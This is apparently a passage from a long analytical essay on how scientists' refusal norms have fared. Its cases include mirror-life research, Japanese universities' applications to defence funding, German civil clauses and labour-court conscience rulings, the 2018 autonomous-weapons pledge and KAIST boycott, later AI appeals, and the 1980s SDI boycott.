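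Zhu's argument is weakest on timing. The delay after his checkpoint depends on how many mirror parts exist by then, and his own laboratory is helping to make them. If the recipe is found in 2035 and the mirror ribosome already exists, governments will have less time than if neither existed. But the 2024 warning did not list ribosomes among the things to prevent, so Zhu can continue his work without defying it.

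Zhu has also joined more than a dozen investigators in a voluntary commitment to prevent the creation of molecules or organisms, of either handedness, that could endanger health or the environment. This is the closest thing to a conscience pledge in the debate. It has much the same gap as the Student Pugwash pledge, because a signer who sincerely believes a mirror bacterium would be harmless can build one without breaking the promise.

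Other Chinese scientists have taken positions in between. Chen, Han and Mu propose rules that get stricter as the risk of the research rises. The disagreement doesn't follow national lines, since the warning has three Chinese authors and people from Canada and other countries outside China have criticized parts of it. People who make mirror molecules tend to want fewer restrictions on research than people who study biosecurity, wherever they live.

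### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

The group that published the warning set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organise further discussion. In February 2025, participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe. At the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, the chair of the ethics committee, Margaret Buckingham, took the same position on research aimed at creating mirror life. A conference in Manchester and a workshop at the US National Academies followed in the autumn. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

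Chinese and American experts also met in Beijing in November 2025. Afterwards, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has close ties to the foreign ministry, issued a joint statement. According to NTI, the two organisations call for national and international frameworks against the risks of mirror life and reaffirm that such organisms "should never be created". One person signed for each organisation. The statement does not bind any laboratory, but the Chinese association would be unlikely to sign something its government opposed.

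The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life is growing. According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), the World Health Organization has published an explainer on the subject and the British government has committed to working on the risks. Several American funders have said they won't pay for research aimed at mirror organisms.

No government seems to have made creating mirror life a crime, and in February 2026 Ireland found that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium either. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds this disappointing, because the moratorium he proposes covers only research meant to lead directly to mirror life, which nobody is known to be doing. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) was still explaining the basics to officials. The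 usual estimate is that scientists could create a mirror organism in ten to thirty years.

### Enforcement after a breach, restraint before a capability

By the four tests, the embryo-editing norm did badly at first. Most of the people able to do the work held back, but one team went ahead and finished before anyone stepped in. The norm became stronger once China attached a prison sentence to it. The mirror-life warning has done better so far. Some capable researchers stopped, nobody is known to have taken their place, and funders changed their plans. But the promise is easy to keep while nobody can make a mirror bacterium. No one who wants to make one has what He Jiankui had in 2018: the tool, the patients, the money and the expectation of a reward.

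Mirror life may stay easier to restrain than embryo editing because the work needs rare skills and years of chemistry. If only five laboratories could attempt it, and each had the same invented 1% chance of trying, the chance that all five would hold back is about 95%, compared with 5% for the 300 embryo-editing teams. The number of laboratories will grow, though, as mirror molecules get cheaper to buy. The main products people want from the field, long-lasting drugs, also don't require a living mirror cell, so a company can obey the rule and still make money. Researchers in autonomous weapons have no such alternative, because armies want to buy the weapons that the signers refuse to build.

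China's government also had little reason not to enforce the norm on embryos. The experiment had embarrassed it abroad, and neither its army nor a large industry wanted edited babies. The case is therefore good evidence that an authoritarian state can quickly turn scientists' opinion into law when it has no use for the work. It provides almost no evidence about what happens when scientists refuse work that the same state has ordered.

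A mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it, which should deter most governments, but a government might still make one if it convinced itself that it had a defence. RAND has been working through scenarios that include political tension leading to a new biological weapon. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially think self-regulation may be enough, but that many of the experts changed their minds after hearing the scenarios.

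## Japan and Germany, where refusal was written into institutions

After the Second World War, scientists in Japan and West Germany shared a reason to refuse weapons work. Their promises became more lasting than individual pledges as they were taken up in an academy's statements, university charters and a labour court's case law. Both countries are also democracies under American protection, so a researcher who refuses may lose a grant or a job but not her liberty. Under these conditions, refusal should be at least as likely to hold there as anywhere else.

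### The Science Council's three statements

The Science Council of Japan has represented the country's scientists since 1949. The Japan Times (2017) describes it as a body under the Cabinet Office that worked independently, with 210 members representing some 840,000 researchers. Although the state funded it, the council did not follow the government's position on military research.

In 1950 the Science Council of Japan declared that scientists would never again do research for the purpose of war. Its members knew what their colleagues had done a few years earlier. Kimoto lists poison gas, biological weapons, experiments on people, and research on death rays and atomic bombs. The Council repeated the promise in 1967, after news broke that the American military had helped pay for a conference of the Physical Society of Japan.

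Both statements are worded like pledges, but the Council's members made them on behalf of other researchers, most of whom had signed nothing. The statements are better described as an attempt to set a norm of refusal for a whole profession. They had little effect outside the universities. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, for example, has built tanks and fighter aircraft for Japan's armed forces for decades.

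The third statement, the Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), is milder. In it, the Council upholds the earlier two and warns that military research is in tension with academic freedom, but leaves the decisions to others. It asks universities to review such projects on technical and ethical grounds and learned societies to write guidelines. *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*, a note by France Diplomatie, summarises the statement as a call for caution, which seems about right.

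### Ten years of applications

The Council wrote the 2017 statement because the defence ministry had started offering universities research money in 2015, through a fund that began with 300 million yen. According to *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021), researchers could publish everything, were given no secret information and faced no interference from officials. The fund paid only for basic research on civilian technology, so applicants could easily see the work as non-military. But the ministry openly states in its brochure that the fund's purpose is to secure Japan's technological superiority.

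The defence ministry publishes the number of applications every year, so the fund is an unusually good test of a refusal norm. The budgets below come from the ministry's overview of the fund. "Universities" includes technical colleges.

| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Applications from universities | Applications from companies and public institutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 |
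| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | about 10 | about 90 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 |

The fall in applications in 2016 is hard to attribute to the norm, because companies and public institutes cut theirs by the same proportion, and the Council's statements had never covered companies. Asonuma (2015), a defence official, reports that the ministry funded only 9 of the 109 proposals it received in the first year, so many applicants in both groups may have decided that the odds were too poor.

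The figures for 2017 are much better evidence. The budget rose eighteenfold that year, and the Council issued its statement about two months before applications closed. Companies and public institutes submitted nearly four times as many proposals as the year before, while universities submitted one fewer. If universities had responded to the money as the others did, they would have submitted about 90 proposals instead of 22. Part of that gap may be due to the ministry's introduction of projects worth up to 2 billion yen over five years, which suit companies better. But smaller grants were available throughout, and universities still submitted only around ten proposals a year after 2017, until 2022.

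The norm held for about six years, in large part because administrators enforced it. The ministry makes its agreements with institutions, so a professor can't take the money if her university refuses, and many universities adopted rules against applying. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up the last year of a project on reducing the drag on ships, citing the Council's statement. The low numbers therefore reflect what universities allowed, and some professors would probably have applied if they could.

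The norm began to weaken in 2023. Between 2022 and 2025, university applications to the fund rose elevenfold, while applications from all others rose 2.4-fold. By then, Hokkaido University was leading one of the fund's large projects, on diamond electronics.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That July, the Council's president, Takaaki Kajita, wrote to a minister that it was no longer possible to divide research simply into dual-use and other work. The Council insisted that its position had not changed, but a university that wanted permission could read the letter as granting it. Universities were also short of money, because their basic state grants had shrunk over two decades and prices were now rising.

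The ministry also made its money easier to accept. For 2025 it added a grant that covers all of a project's costs, and its outline of the changes (2025) describes the grant as support for research that scientists initiate themselves rather than research the ministry commissions. This probably explains part of the jump from 44 to 123, but it can't explain the two doublings that came before.

Most of Japan's roughly 800 universities still don't apply, so the norm has not disappeared. According to the ministry's notice on applications for fiscal 2025, universities submitted 36% of the proposals, down from 53% in 2015. But the change since 2022 is the largest in the fund's history, and the March 2026 call for applications offered the new type of grant again.

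### The law of 2025

Meanwhile, the Council's relations with the government had worsened. In October 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six scholars whom the Council had nominated as members, and he never properly explained why. In June 2025 parliament passed a law that makes the Council a corporation separate from the state, effective October 2026.

Formally, this makes the Council more independent, since the prime minister no longer appoints its members. Many national academies elsewhere are also outside the government. But the prime minister now appoints the Council's auditors and the committee that evaluates its work, and the new law drops the old preamble with its commitment to peace. Opponents fear the Council will avoid offending the government because it has to satisfy evaluators and look for outside income.

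The law can't have caused the surge in university applications, because applications for 2025 closed on 21 May, three weeks before the law passed. If it has any effect, it will be on whether the Council ever issues a fourth statement.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

On 5 April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, called tactical nuclear weapons basically a further development of artillery, and said that German troops would need the newest types. Eighteen eminent scientists answered him a week later, according to the federation of German scientists (VDW, 2024). In their declaration, the Göttingen Eighteen (Göttinger Achtzehn, 1957) explained that a tactical nuclear weapon is as destructive as a normal atomic bomb, and promised that none of them would take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons in any way.

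The signers were highly qualified. Otto Hahn had co-discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg had been a leader of Germany's wartime uranium research. According to *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?*, both sat on the government's atomic commission, which Franz Josef Strauss had chaired before he became defence minister. In *Protest der Physiker*, Lorenz studies each signer and finds that they acted together for quite different motives.

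The German physicists who signed the 1957 declaration seem to have kept their promise not to work on nuclear weapons, but nobody asked them to break it. Adenauer had already renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons on German soil in 1954. In 1957 he wanted German aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads, which didn't require German physicists to build a bomb. The promise made the declaration more believable, but any effect the declaration had came through public opinion.

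The public reacted to the declaration, which the University of Göttingen links to the "fight the nuclear death" movement that spread across the country in 1958. *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a statement by the German Physical Society (DPG), goes further and says the debate contributed substantially to the government's retreat and to Germany remaining without nuclear weapons.

This probably gives the declaration too much credit. Adenauer won an absolute majority in September 1957. That November, Strauss secretly agreed with his French and Italian counterparts to cooperate on nuclear weapons, and Charles de Gaulle ended the scheme after he took power in France in 1958. In March 1958, the West German parliament voted for nuclear-capable arms. American warheads for German forces followed, under an arrangement known as nuclear sharing in which Germany still takes part. The declaration may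 have made a purely German bomb harder to propose, but Germany's allies had their own strong reasons to prevent one.

### Civil clauses and Bavaria's ban on them

A civil clause is a rule, usually in a university's charter, that limits research to civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986, and dozens of German universities now have one. The word "civilian" excludes work for the army, but "peaceful" leaves much the same loophole as the Student Pugwash pledge, because professors who believe that a strong army prevents wars can count work for it as peaceful.

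Civil clauses apply to everyone at a university, including people who disagree with them, and they rarely carry penalties. A clause can keep a campus out of weapons research without making that research much harder to do, because the defence ministry can commission it from many other institutions, such as the armed forces' own two universities and several institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large applied-research organisation.

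Bavaria banned civil clauses with a law that took effect on 1 August 2024, although no Bavarian university seems to have had one. Under the law, universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and they had to do so if the science ministry, at the army's request, declared it necessary for national security. A teachers' union and, by junge Welt's count, more than 200 other plaintiffs challenged the law through a procedure open to anyone.

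On 3 March 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court struck down universities' duty to cooperate with the army. *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026), by the union GEW Bayern, calls the ruling a great success, but its grounds were narrow. The court found that only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, and that the law breached academic freedom because Bavaria had no power to pass it. It did not decide that forcing universities to work with the army is wrong in itself, so the federal parliament could still try to impose such a duty.

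The judges left the ban on civil clauses in place. They dismissed the challenge to it as inadmissible, partly because only a university could complain about a loss of self-government, and none had joined the case. They also reasoned that the ban helps academic freedom, because a civil clause stops professors who want to do military research. Researchers who object may still limit their own work to non-military purposes.

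Individual and institutional refusal usually go together, but in Bavaria a professor can refuse while her university can't refuse on behalf of all its professors. If she refuses alone, a colleague can still do the work. The Japanese figures suggest how much difference an institution's refusal makes.

### The judgment of 24 May 1989

Civil clauses have never protected company researchers. In Germany, their main protection comes from a case at Beecham-Wülfing, the German branch of a British pharmaceutical company. In the 1980s, researchers there were working on a substance to suppress vomiting. It might help cancer patients, but company papers also mentioned its possible use in a nuclear war, since vomiting is an early symptom of radiation sickness. Some of the researchers feared that armies would be more willing to consider nuclear war if irradiated soldiers could keep fighting. They refused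 to continue, and the company dismissed them.

In 1989, the Federal Labour Court overturned a ruling in the company's favour and sent the case back to the lower court. Employment contracts usually describe a job only in general terms and let the employer fill in the details by giving instructions. German law requires employers to use that power reasonably, and the court held that an instruction may be unreasonable if it forces an employee into a conflict of conscience that the employer could have avoided.

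Later courts have explained how this works, most fully in *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), the Federal Labour Court's case on a Muslim shop worker who would not stack shelves with alcohol. The employee must tell the employer about the conflict and explain why this particular task causes it. A court then checks whether the conflict is serious and genuine, but not whether the employee's moral view is correct. In the drug case, it was therefore not for a judge to decide whether the substance made nuclear war more likely.

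The court next weighs the employee's freedom of conscience against the employer's freedom to run a business. If the employee wins, her refusal is not a breach of contract, and the employer can't dismiss her for misconduct.

The employer can still move the employee to other work and give the task to someone else. If it has no other suitable work, it can dismiss her on the ground that she is unable to do the job. An employee who knew when she signed the contract that her conscience would forbid all of the work can't normally claim protection for refusing it. In 2011, the judges sent the shop worker's case back because nobody had established whether the shop had another job for him.

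The 1989 judgment protects the person who refuses but does not stop the project. The anti-vomiting drug went on sale in the early 1990s as granisetron, and cancer patients still take it.

### What an AI researcher could claim today

Suppose an engineer at a large software company in Munich has worked on medical imaging for years, and her manager asks her to adapt the model so that a drone can pick out people to attack. She has a strong case for refusing because the task is closely tied to killing, she could not have expected it, and a company that size probably has other work for her. A pledge she signed years earlier would help prove that her objection is sincere. A court will enforce her right to refuse, unlike the right to withdraw in the UNESCO Recommendation.

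Her position would be weaker if the manager only wanted a better version of the general-purpose image detector that the company sells to hospitals and the army. In a recent case that suggests why, a tram driver who had been a recognised conscientious objector since 1993 refused to drive a tram painted in camouflage colours with a recruiting slogan for the armed forces. The Munich Labour Court (2026) accepted that his conflict was genuine, but ruled in May 2026 that he must drive it.

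The judges treated refusing armed service as the core of what freedom of conscience protects, and gave an objection less weight the less the task resembled armed service. His objection to driving a tram with an advertisement on it therefore received little weight. He had also had to drive the tram only once in about 21 months, and exempting him would have obliged the company to treat some 5,000 other employees the same way. His appeal is pending, so a higher court may rule differently.

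Much AI work falls between the drone and the tram. An engineer who builds a component with many uses would have to show how it leads to the thing she objects to, and how often she would have to work on it. A start-up that makes only targeting software has no other job to move her to. If it has ten employees or fewer, the general law against unfair dismissal doesn't cover her either.

Few people have tried any of this. In *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*, Witschen noted that the German constitution guarantees freedom of conscience without giving parliament the usual power to limit it, but that courts seldom applied the right outside cases about military service. No AI researcher seems to have brought a case like the one from 1989, though some may have settled quietly with their employers, which would leave no judgment to cite.

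### Why the norms lasted and why they are weakening

In the early years, memory of the war did much to sustain these refusals. The scientists behind the statements of 1950 and 1957 had seen what their profession did under the previous governments, and some had taken part. But anyone who was 25 in 1945 would be 106 now, and people who learned about the war at school can set it aside more easily.

Both countries' constitutions strengthened the norms. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, which made it awkward for a public university to defend military research. Germany's constitutional protection of conscience made the 1989 judgment possible. Neither provision has changed since 2022, so the norms must have weakened for other reasons.

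The alliance with the United States probably explains more. American troops and nuclear weapons defended both countries, so a physicist in Göttingen or Kyoto could refuse weapons work without believing that she was leaving her neighbours defenceless. In that sense both norms depended on American protection, although nobody wrote that condition down.

Since 2022 that condition has looked less secure. Japan decided in December 2022 to raise its defence spending to about 2% of national income, with China and North Korea in mind. Bavaria's government defended its law in court by pointing to Russia's attack on Ukraine. Some Germans have returned to the question of 1957. VDW's *Zur Verschärfung der Debatte um Sicherheit für Europa mittels Atombewaffnung* (2024) describes an alarmingly polarised debate about new nuclear weapons for Europe. The timing of the Japanese applications fits this explanation,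 since they started to rise in the first round held after universities had had a year to think about the invasion.

### Weapons research in other countries

Neither country's restraint seems to have reduced weapons research elsewhere. Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb a month after the Göttingen declaration, and France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. No government is known to have cut a programme because Japanese or German scientists refused to work on weapons. The United States supplied much of what these scientists declined to develop, so their refusal may have moved some of the work to American laboratories.

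The best counterargument is that the Göttingen Eighteen, if they helped keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, also restrained weapons research abroad. The Soviet Union strongly opposed a German bomb, which could have pushed it and others to build more weapons. But the decision belonged to the West German government, and the Eighteen were only one of several influences on it, and a weak one compared with Washington.

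Japan's refusals were too small to matter to foreign defence ministries, and would have been too small even if every Japanese university had stayed away and no company had applied in its place. The whole fund for 2025 is worth roughly $75 million, about one two-thousandth of what the Pentagon spends each year on research and development.

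## The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and the boycott of a Korean university

Japan's universities and Germany's courts could uphold a refusal only within their own countries. In 2018, AI researchers tried two ways of refusing across borders. In April, a few dozen professors from around the world threatened to boycott a South Korean university and got the assurance they wanted within days. In July, more than two thousand people promised not to help build lethal autonomous weapons anywhere, but armies have continued to develop them.

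### What the signers promised

The Future of Life Institute announced its Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge on 18 July 2018, at an AI conference in Stockholm. The signers promise that they will not take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, or "support" any of these activities. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reports that 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed at launch. The institute now counts 5,218 signatures.

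The pledge applies whatever other people or countries do. The signers present it as a stopgap, saying they will hold themselves to a high standard because there are no strong international laws against the weapons yet. They also warn that a single group acting alone could start an arms race. That risk is a good reason to want a treaty, but it also suggests that a pledge might fail, because the group that builds the weapon is unlikely to have signed.

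The pledge covers less than it seems to. Conn explained at the launch that the definition excluded the drones of the time, which people controlled, and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. An engineer who signed could therefore write software that helps a drone recognise soldiers, as long as an officer approves each attack. The army could later remove the approval step and keep using her software. A strict reader might count her work as "support", but nobody is responsible for deciding such questions.

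It is also unclear what an organisation's signature means. University College London signed, as did an architecture firm and an order of nuns, but the pledge doesn't specify whether a university's signature binds its professors. Google DeepMind signed too, though its parent company later returned to Pentagon work.

### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute publishes the signers' names, with jobs and employers for those who gave them. A rough count by stated affiliation gives these figures:

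| Country | Signers | Among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Well over 100 | Professors at most of the leading computer science departments, dozens of Google engineers |
| Russia | About 10 | Two founders of Promobot, a robot maker |
| Mainland China | About 6 | An AI professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a researcher at Tencent's research institute |
| South Korea | 5 | An engineering professor at KAIST, two law professors |
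| Israel | 3 | A professor and a doctoral student at Ben-Gurion University |

Russia, China, South Korea and Israel together account for about 24 names, less than 0.5 per cent of the total. The true figures are probably higher, because many signers gave no affiliation. Fear may have kept some Russian and Chinese researchers away, but it can't be the whole explanation, since signing carries little risk in South Korea or Israel. The English-language campaign may have reached few people there. Researchers in countries with hostile neighbours may also be less willing to give up a weapon.

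About a dozen signers named a military or defence employer. They included a researcher at the French defence and electronics company Thales, a scientist at Sweden's defence research agency and an intern at a US Navy research centre. Others, such as a private in the Slovenian army, were serving in the armed forces and were unlikely to be designing weapons.

By contrast, more than 60 signers listed Google or DeepMind as their employer, and hundreds more were professors of computer science or robotics. Many of these people could have done the work, so the pledge passes the first test better than its open sign-up form suggests. The list also includes a ballet dancer, a welder and at least one poet. Some people appear twice, including the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto.

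However, most of the signers who were able to build autonomous weapons worked in places that were not building them. Nobody had offered them such work, so their refusal left no post empty. The pledge could still have an effect if it stopped some of them from accepting an offer later, but this is hard to check. The institute uses email verification, spam filters and a staff review to confirm that a person signed, but these can't show whether the person kept the promise.

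### The boycott, from February to April 2018

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Korea Times reported that the two were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. According to Fortune (2018), local news also reported plans for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

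Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, started asking KAIST about the centre in early March. In Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell recalled that Walsh waited two weeks before proposing a boycott and asking other researchers to sign.

In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh and colleagues (2018) declared that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST". They would not visit the university, host its staff or contribute to any research project that involved it. The boycott would end when Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

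The letter has 57 names, although the organisers' press release counted 56. The signers came from 30 countries and territories and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers. One signer, Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University, worked in mainland China, and none worked in South Korea, Russia or Israel. Zhou was pressuring a foreign university, which is much safer than refusing work for his own government.

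The organisers released the letter on 4 April, five days before a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. KAIST denied the accusation after a magazine contacted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). Shin said that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and promised that it would not do research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

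In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, Walsh said that KAIST had left some questions unanswered, and that he had heard the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. He told IFLScience that he doubted that people could keep meaningful control of such a submarine during an underwater mission. But after he consulted the other signers, they called off the boycott on 9 April, the day the UN meeting opened.

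### Why KAIST gave way so quickly

KAIST depended on the researchers who were threatening to boycott it. It had 60 professors working on AI and ranked among the world's top hundred universities, and it needed foreign visitors, joint projects and a good reputation to keep that rank. Discover describes the researchers' expertise as a bargaining tool in future collaborations.

The researchers who threatened to boycott KAIST were unusually hard to replace. They had never worked on the project, but they threatened to withhold their own collaboration and approval. KAIST couldn't get these from anyone else, because a large share of the world's best-known AI professors had signed the boycott letter.

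The signers also risked little, since each only had to avoid one university. KAIST gave up little too, as Shin didn't have to close the centre, break with Hanwha or return any money. If he had never planned to build autonomous weapons, his promise didn't require him to change anything. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, so KAIST could largely decide for itself what its promise allowed.

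Hanwha had been much harder to influence. Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, quotes the organisers' statement that Norway had excluded the company from its $380 billion state investment fund in 2008. Norway objected to Hanwha's cluster munitions, which are banned by an international treaty that South Korea never joined. Ten years later, the company was still making them. Losing one foreign investor does less harm to an arms maker that sells to its own government than losing foreign colleagues does to a university.

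The choice of target also shows the limits of a boycott. When Walsh announced this one, he said that the United States, China, Russia and Britain were among the countries developing prototypes of autonomous weapons, but the signers boycotted a university in South Korea. Boycotting the leading American universities would have cut many signers off from their closest collaborators, and four of the 57 worked in the United States. A boycott would put little pressure on a secret laboratory in Russia or China, because it has no foreign visitors to lose.

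A boycott by foreign researchers can therefore put useful pressure on an open university that wants an international reputation, but not on most of the places where armies develop weapons. Threatening a boycott also works better than carrying it out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many Western governments and universities cut their ties with Russian institutions, which then had little left to lose from another boycott.

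A boycott can also hurt people who agree with it. The boycott's signers threatened every department at KAIST, although they objected to only one centre. Three months later, Dae-Shik Kim, a KAIST professor, signed the weapons pledge.

### What the boycott changed at the laboratory

The Discover headline says the boycott threat ended a "killer robot" project, but KAIST never admitted this. If KAIST was telling the truth, it had no such project to end. If it wasn't, it may have changed its plans or only described them more carefully.

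The centre's original announcement listed four subjects: command and decision systems, navigation for very large unmanned submarines, aircraft training systems, and object tracking and recognition. An engineer could use at least three of these to build an autonomous weapon, though none is necessarily one. Shin's promise allowed work on all four to continue as long as people kept meaningful control of any resulting weapon.

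The signers had asked only for assurances, so the agreement assigned nobody to check what the laboratory did next. They could visit KAIST again and ask questions, but a defence laboratory doesn't have to show visitors its work. KAIST also kept working with the Hanwha group, and the two opened a joint space research centre in 2021. This doesn't mean KAIST broke its promise, which was never about Hanwha. But the promise is evidence only that KAIST cared about its reputation abroad, so it doesn't establish that the boycott passed the fourth test.

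### From promises to appeals

The best-known AI statements since then have mostly asked others to act. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* to compare the 2018 pledge with the institute's petitions. It also includes the KAIST letter and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched in September 2025.

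| Document | What signers ask or promise | Signers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons open letter, 2015 | Ask for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons | 34,378 |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | Promise to cut ties until KAIST gives assurances | 57 |
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, 2018 | Promise to refuse the work, and ask governments for laws | 5,218 |
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, 2023 | Ask AI laboratories to stop training larger models for at least six months | 31,810 |
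| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Ask for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" | 134,015 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Ask governments for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations |

The superintelligence statement has about 26 times as many signatures as the weapons pledge, but it concerns a different subject and came out when far more people were worried about AI. The 2015 letter is a fairer comparison because it had the same organiser and subject as the pledge, and it has between six and seven times as many signatures. People may be more willing to ask for a ban than to promise something themselves, though the letter came first and some of its signers may have felt they had already expressed their view.

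Like the superintelligence statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not ask signers to refuse anything. It addresses governments for practical reasons. Its organisers argue that a treaty would stop companies from escaping one country's rules by moving to a less strict one. National regulators could then license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate could check compliance, which a researcher's promise does not provide for, just as it provides no licensing, penalties or barrier to relocation.

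Refusing to build superintelligence is also harder than refusing to build a weapon. An engineer can usually tell whether she is working on a missile, at least once she knows what the parts are for, but a researcher who makes a model slightly better at mathematics can't easily tell whether she has helped to build a superintelligence. A pledge would have to name more specific work, such as training models above a certain size, and the signers would probably disagree about the limit.

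An appeal to governments can also attract people who would never sign a pledge. The Red Lines signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, who could sign without leaving their jobs. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University also signed, as did the Chinese AI company Z.ai and Yi Zeng, the Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who signed the weapons pledge. Chinese institutions are much better represented among the few hundred Red Lines signers than among the pledge's five thousand, although the signatures don't show what those institutions' members say in China.

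The main argument against the shift is that it lets the people with the most influence over AI ask someone else to restrain it. Unlike a former president, a chief scientist can at least refuse to work on a model. If he signs an appeal and goes back to work, he gets some credit for caution without slowing anything down. He could reply, perhaps correctly, that a rival would replace him or overtake his company, but that is an argument for a conditional pledge, and neither 2025 document contains one.

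Refusal can also make an appeal more persuasive. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to remove limits on fully autonomous weapons from a Pentagon contract, and the Red Lines organisers cite this as a sign of progress.

The wording on weapons has become weaker too. One of the Red Lines campaign's examples of a possible red line is a ban on the "deployment and use" of weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The 2018 signers had also renounced development and manufacture, the stages where most researchers would be involved. The campaign doesn't commit its signers even to the narrower ban, because it leaves the choice of red lines to later negotiations.

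### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks since 2018

Armies now have weapons that come close to the pledge's definition, and some may meet it. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones used in Libya the year before had been programmed to attack targets without a data link to an operator. In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can follow a target and strike it after jamming has cut off the pilot. In many of these attacks a person chooses the target first, so an engineer who signed the pledge could argue that it allows her to work on such drones.

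Researchers are unlikely to hold back this kind of software by refusing to work on it, because much of it builds on openly published object-recognition methods that a small team can adapt to a cheap drone.

Governments have moved slowly. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. In late 2017, 22 countries supported a ban. By April 2018 there were 26, including China, which wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development. The pledge's website now lists 30.

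In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution the following year. These resolutions aren't binding, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments also don't seem to have reached the broader agreement that the Red Lines signers wanted by the end of 2026.

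The pledge's organisers could fairly answer that they never expected to stop the weapons by leaving armies short of engineers. At the launch, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke of stigmatising the technology, as earlier campaigners had done with biological weapons. The strong opposition in the 2019 survey of conference authors is some evidence of such a stigma among researchers. But the survey was run only once, so it can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's mind or whether the signers only stated what most of their field already believed.

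## Refusal in the United States, from missile defence to the Pentagon's AI contracts

More than thirty years before the 2018 weapons pledge, thousands of American scientists promised to refuse missile defence work. Unlike most of the 2018 signers, they were turning down money that a government office was then offering. Researchers in the United States can criticise a weapons programme in the press, resign and usually find other work, so refusal should be more likely to restrain the military there than in any other major power.

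### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless by shooting them down. Its official name was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but most people called it Star Wars. In spring 1985 the SDI office started recruiting university scientists. It received some 3,000 inquiries, and its boast of an overwhelming response helped provoke a boycott.

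Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote separate petitions that they later merged. The merged text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, commits signers "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encourages others to join them. This promise is much clearer than the one in the 2018 weapons pledge, because it is easier to establish whether a professor has an SDI grant than whether an engineer "supports" a weapon.

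The signers' objections were as much technical as moral. Sheldon Glashow of Harvard told Physics Today that physicists found the idea of a foolproof shield more insulting to their scientific judgment than to their moral sensibilities. The technical objections probably attracted signers who did not oppose weapons research in general.

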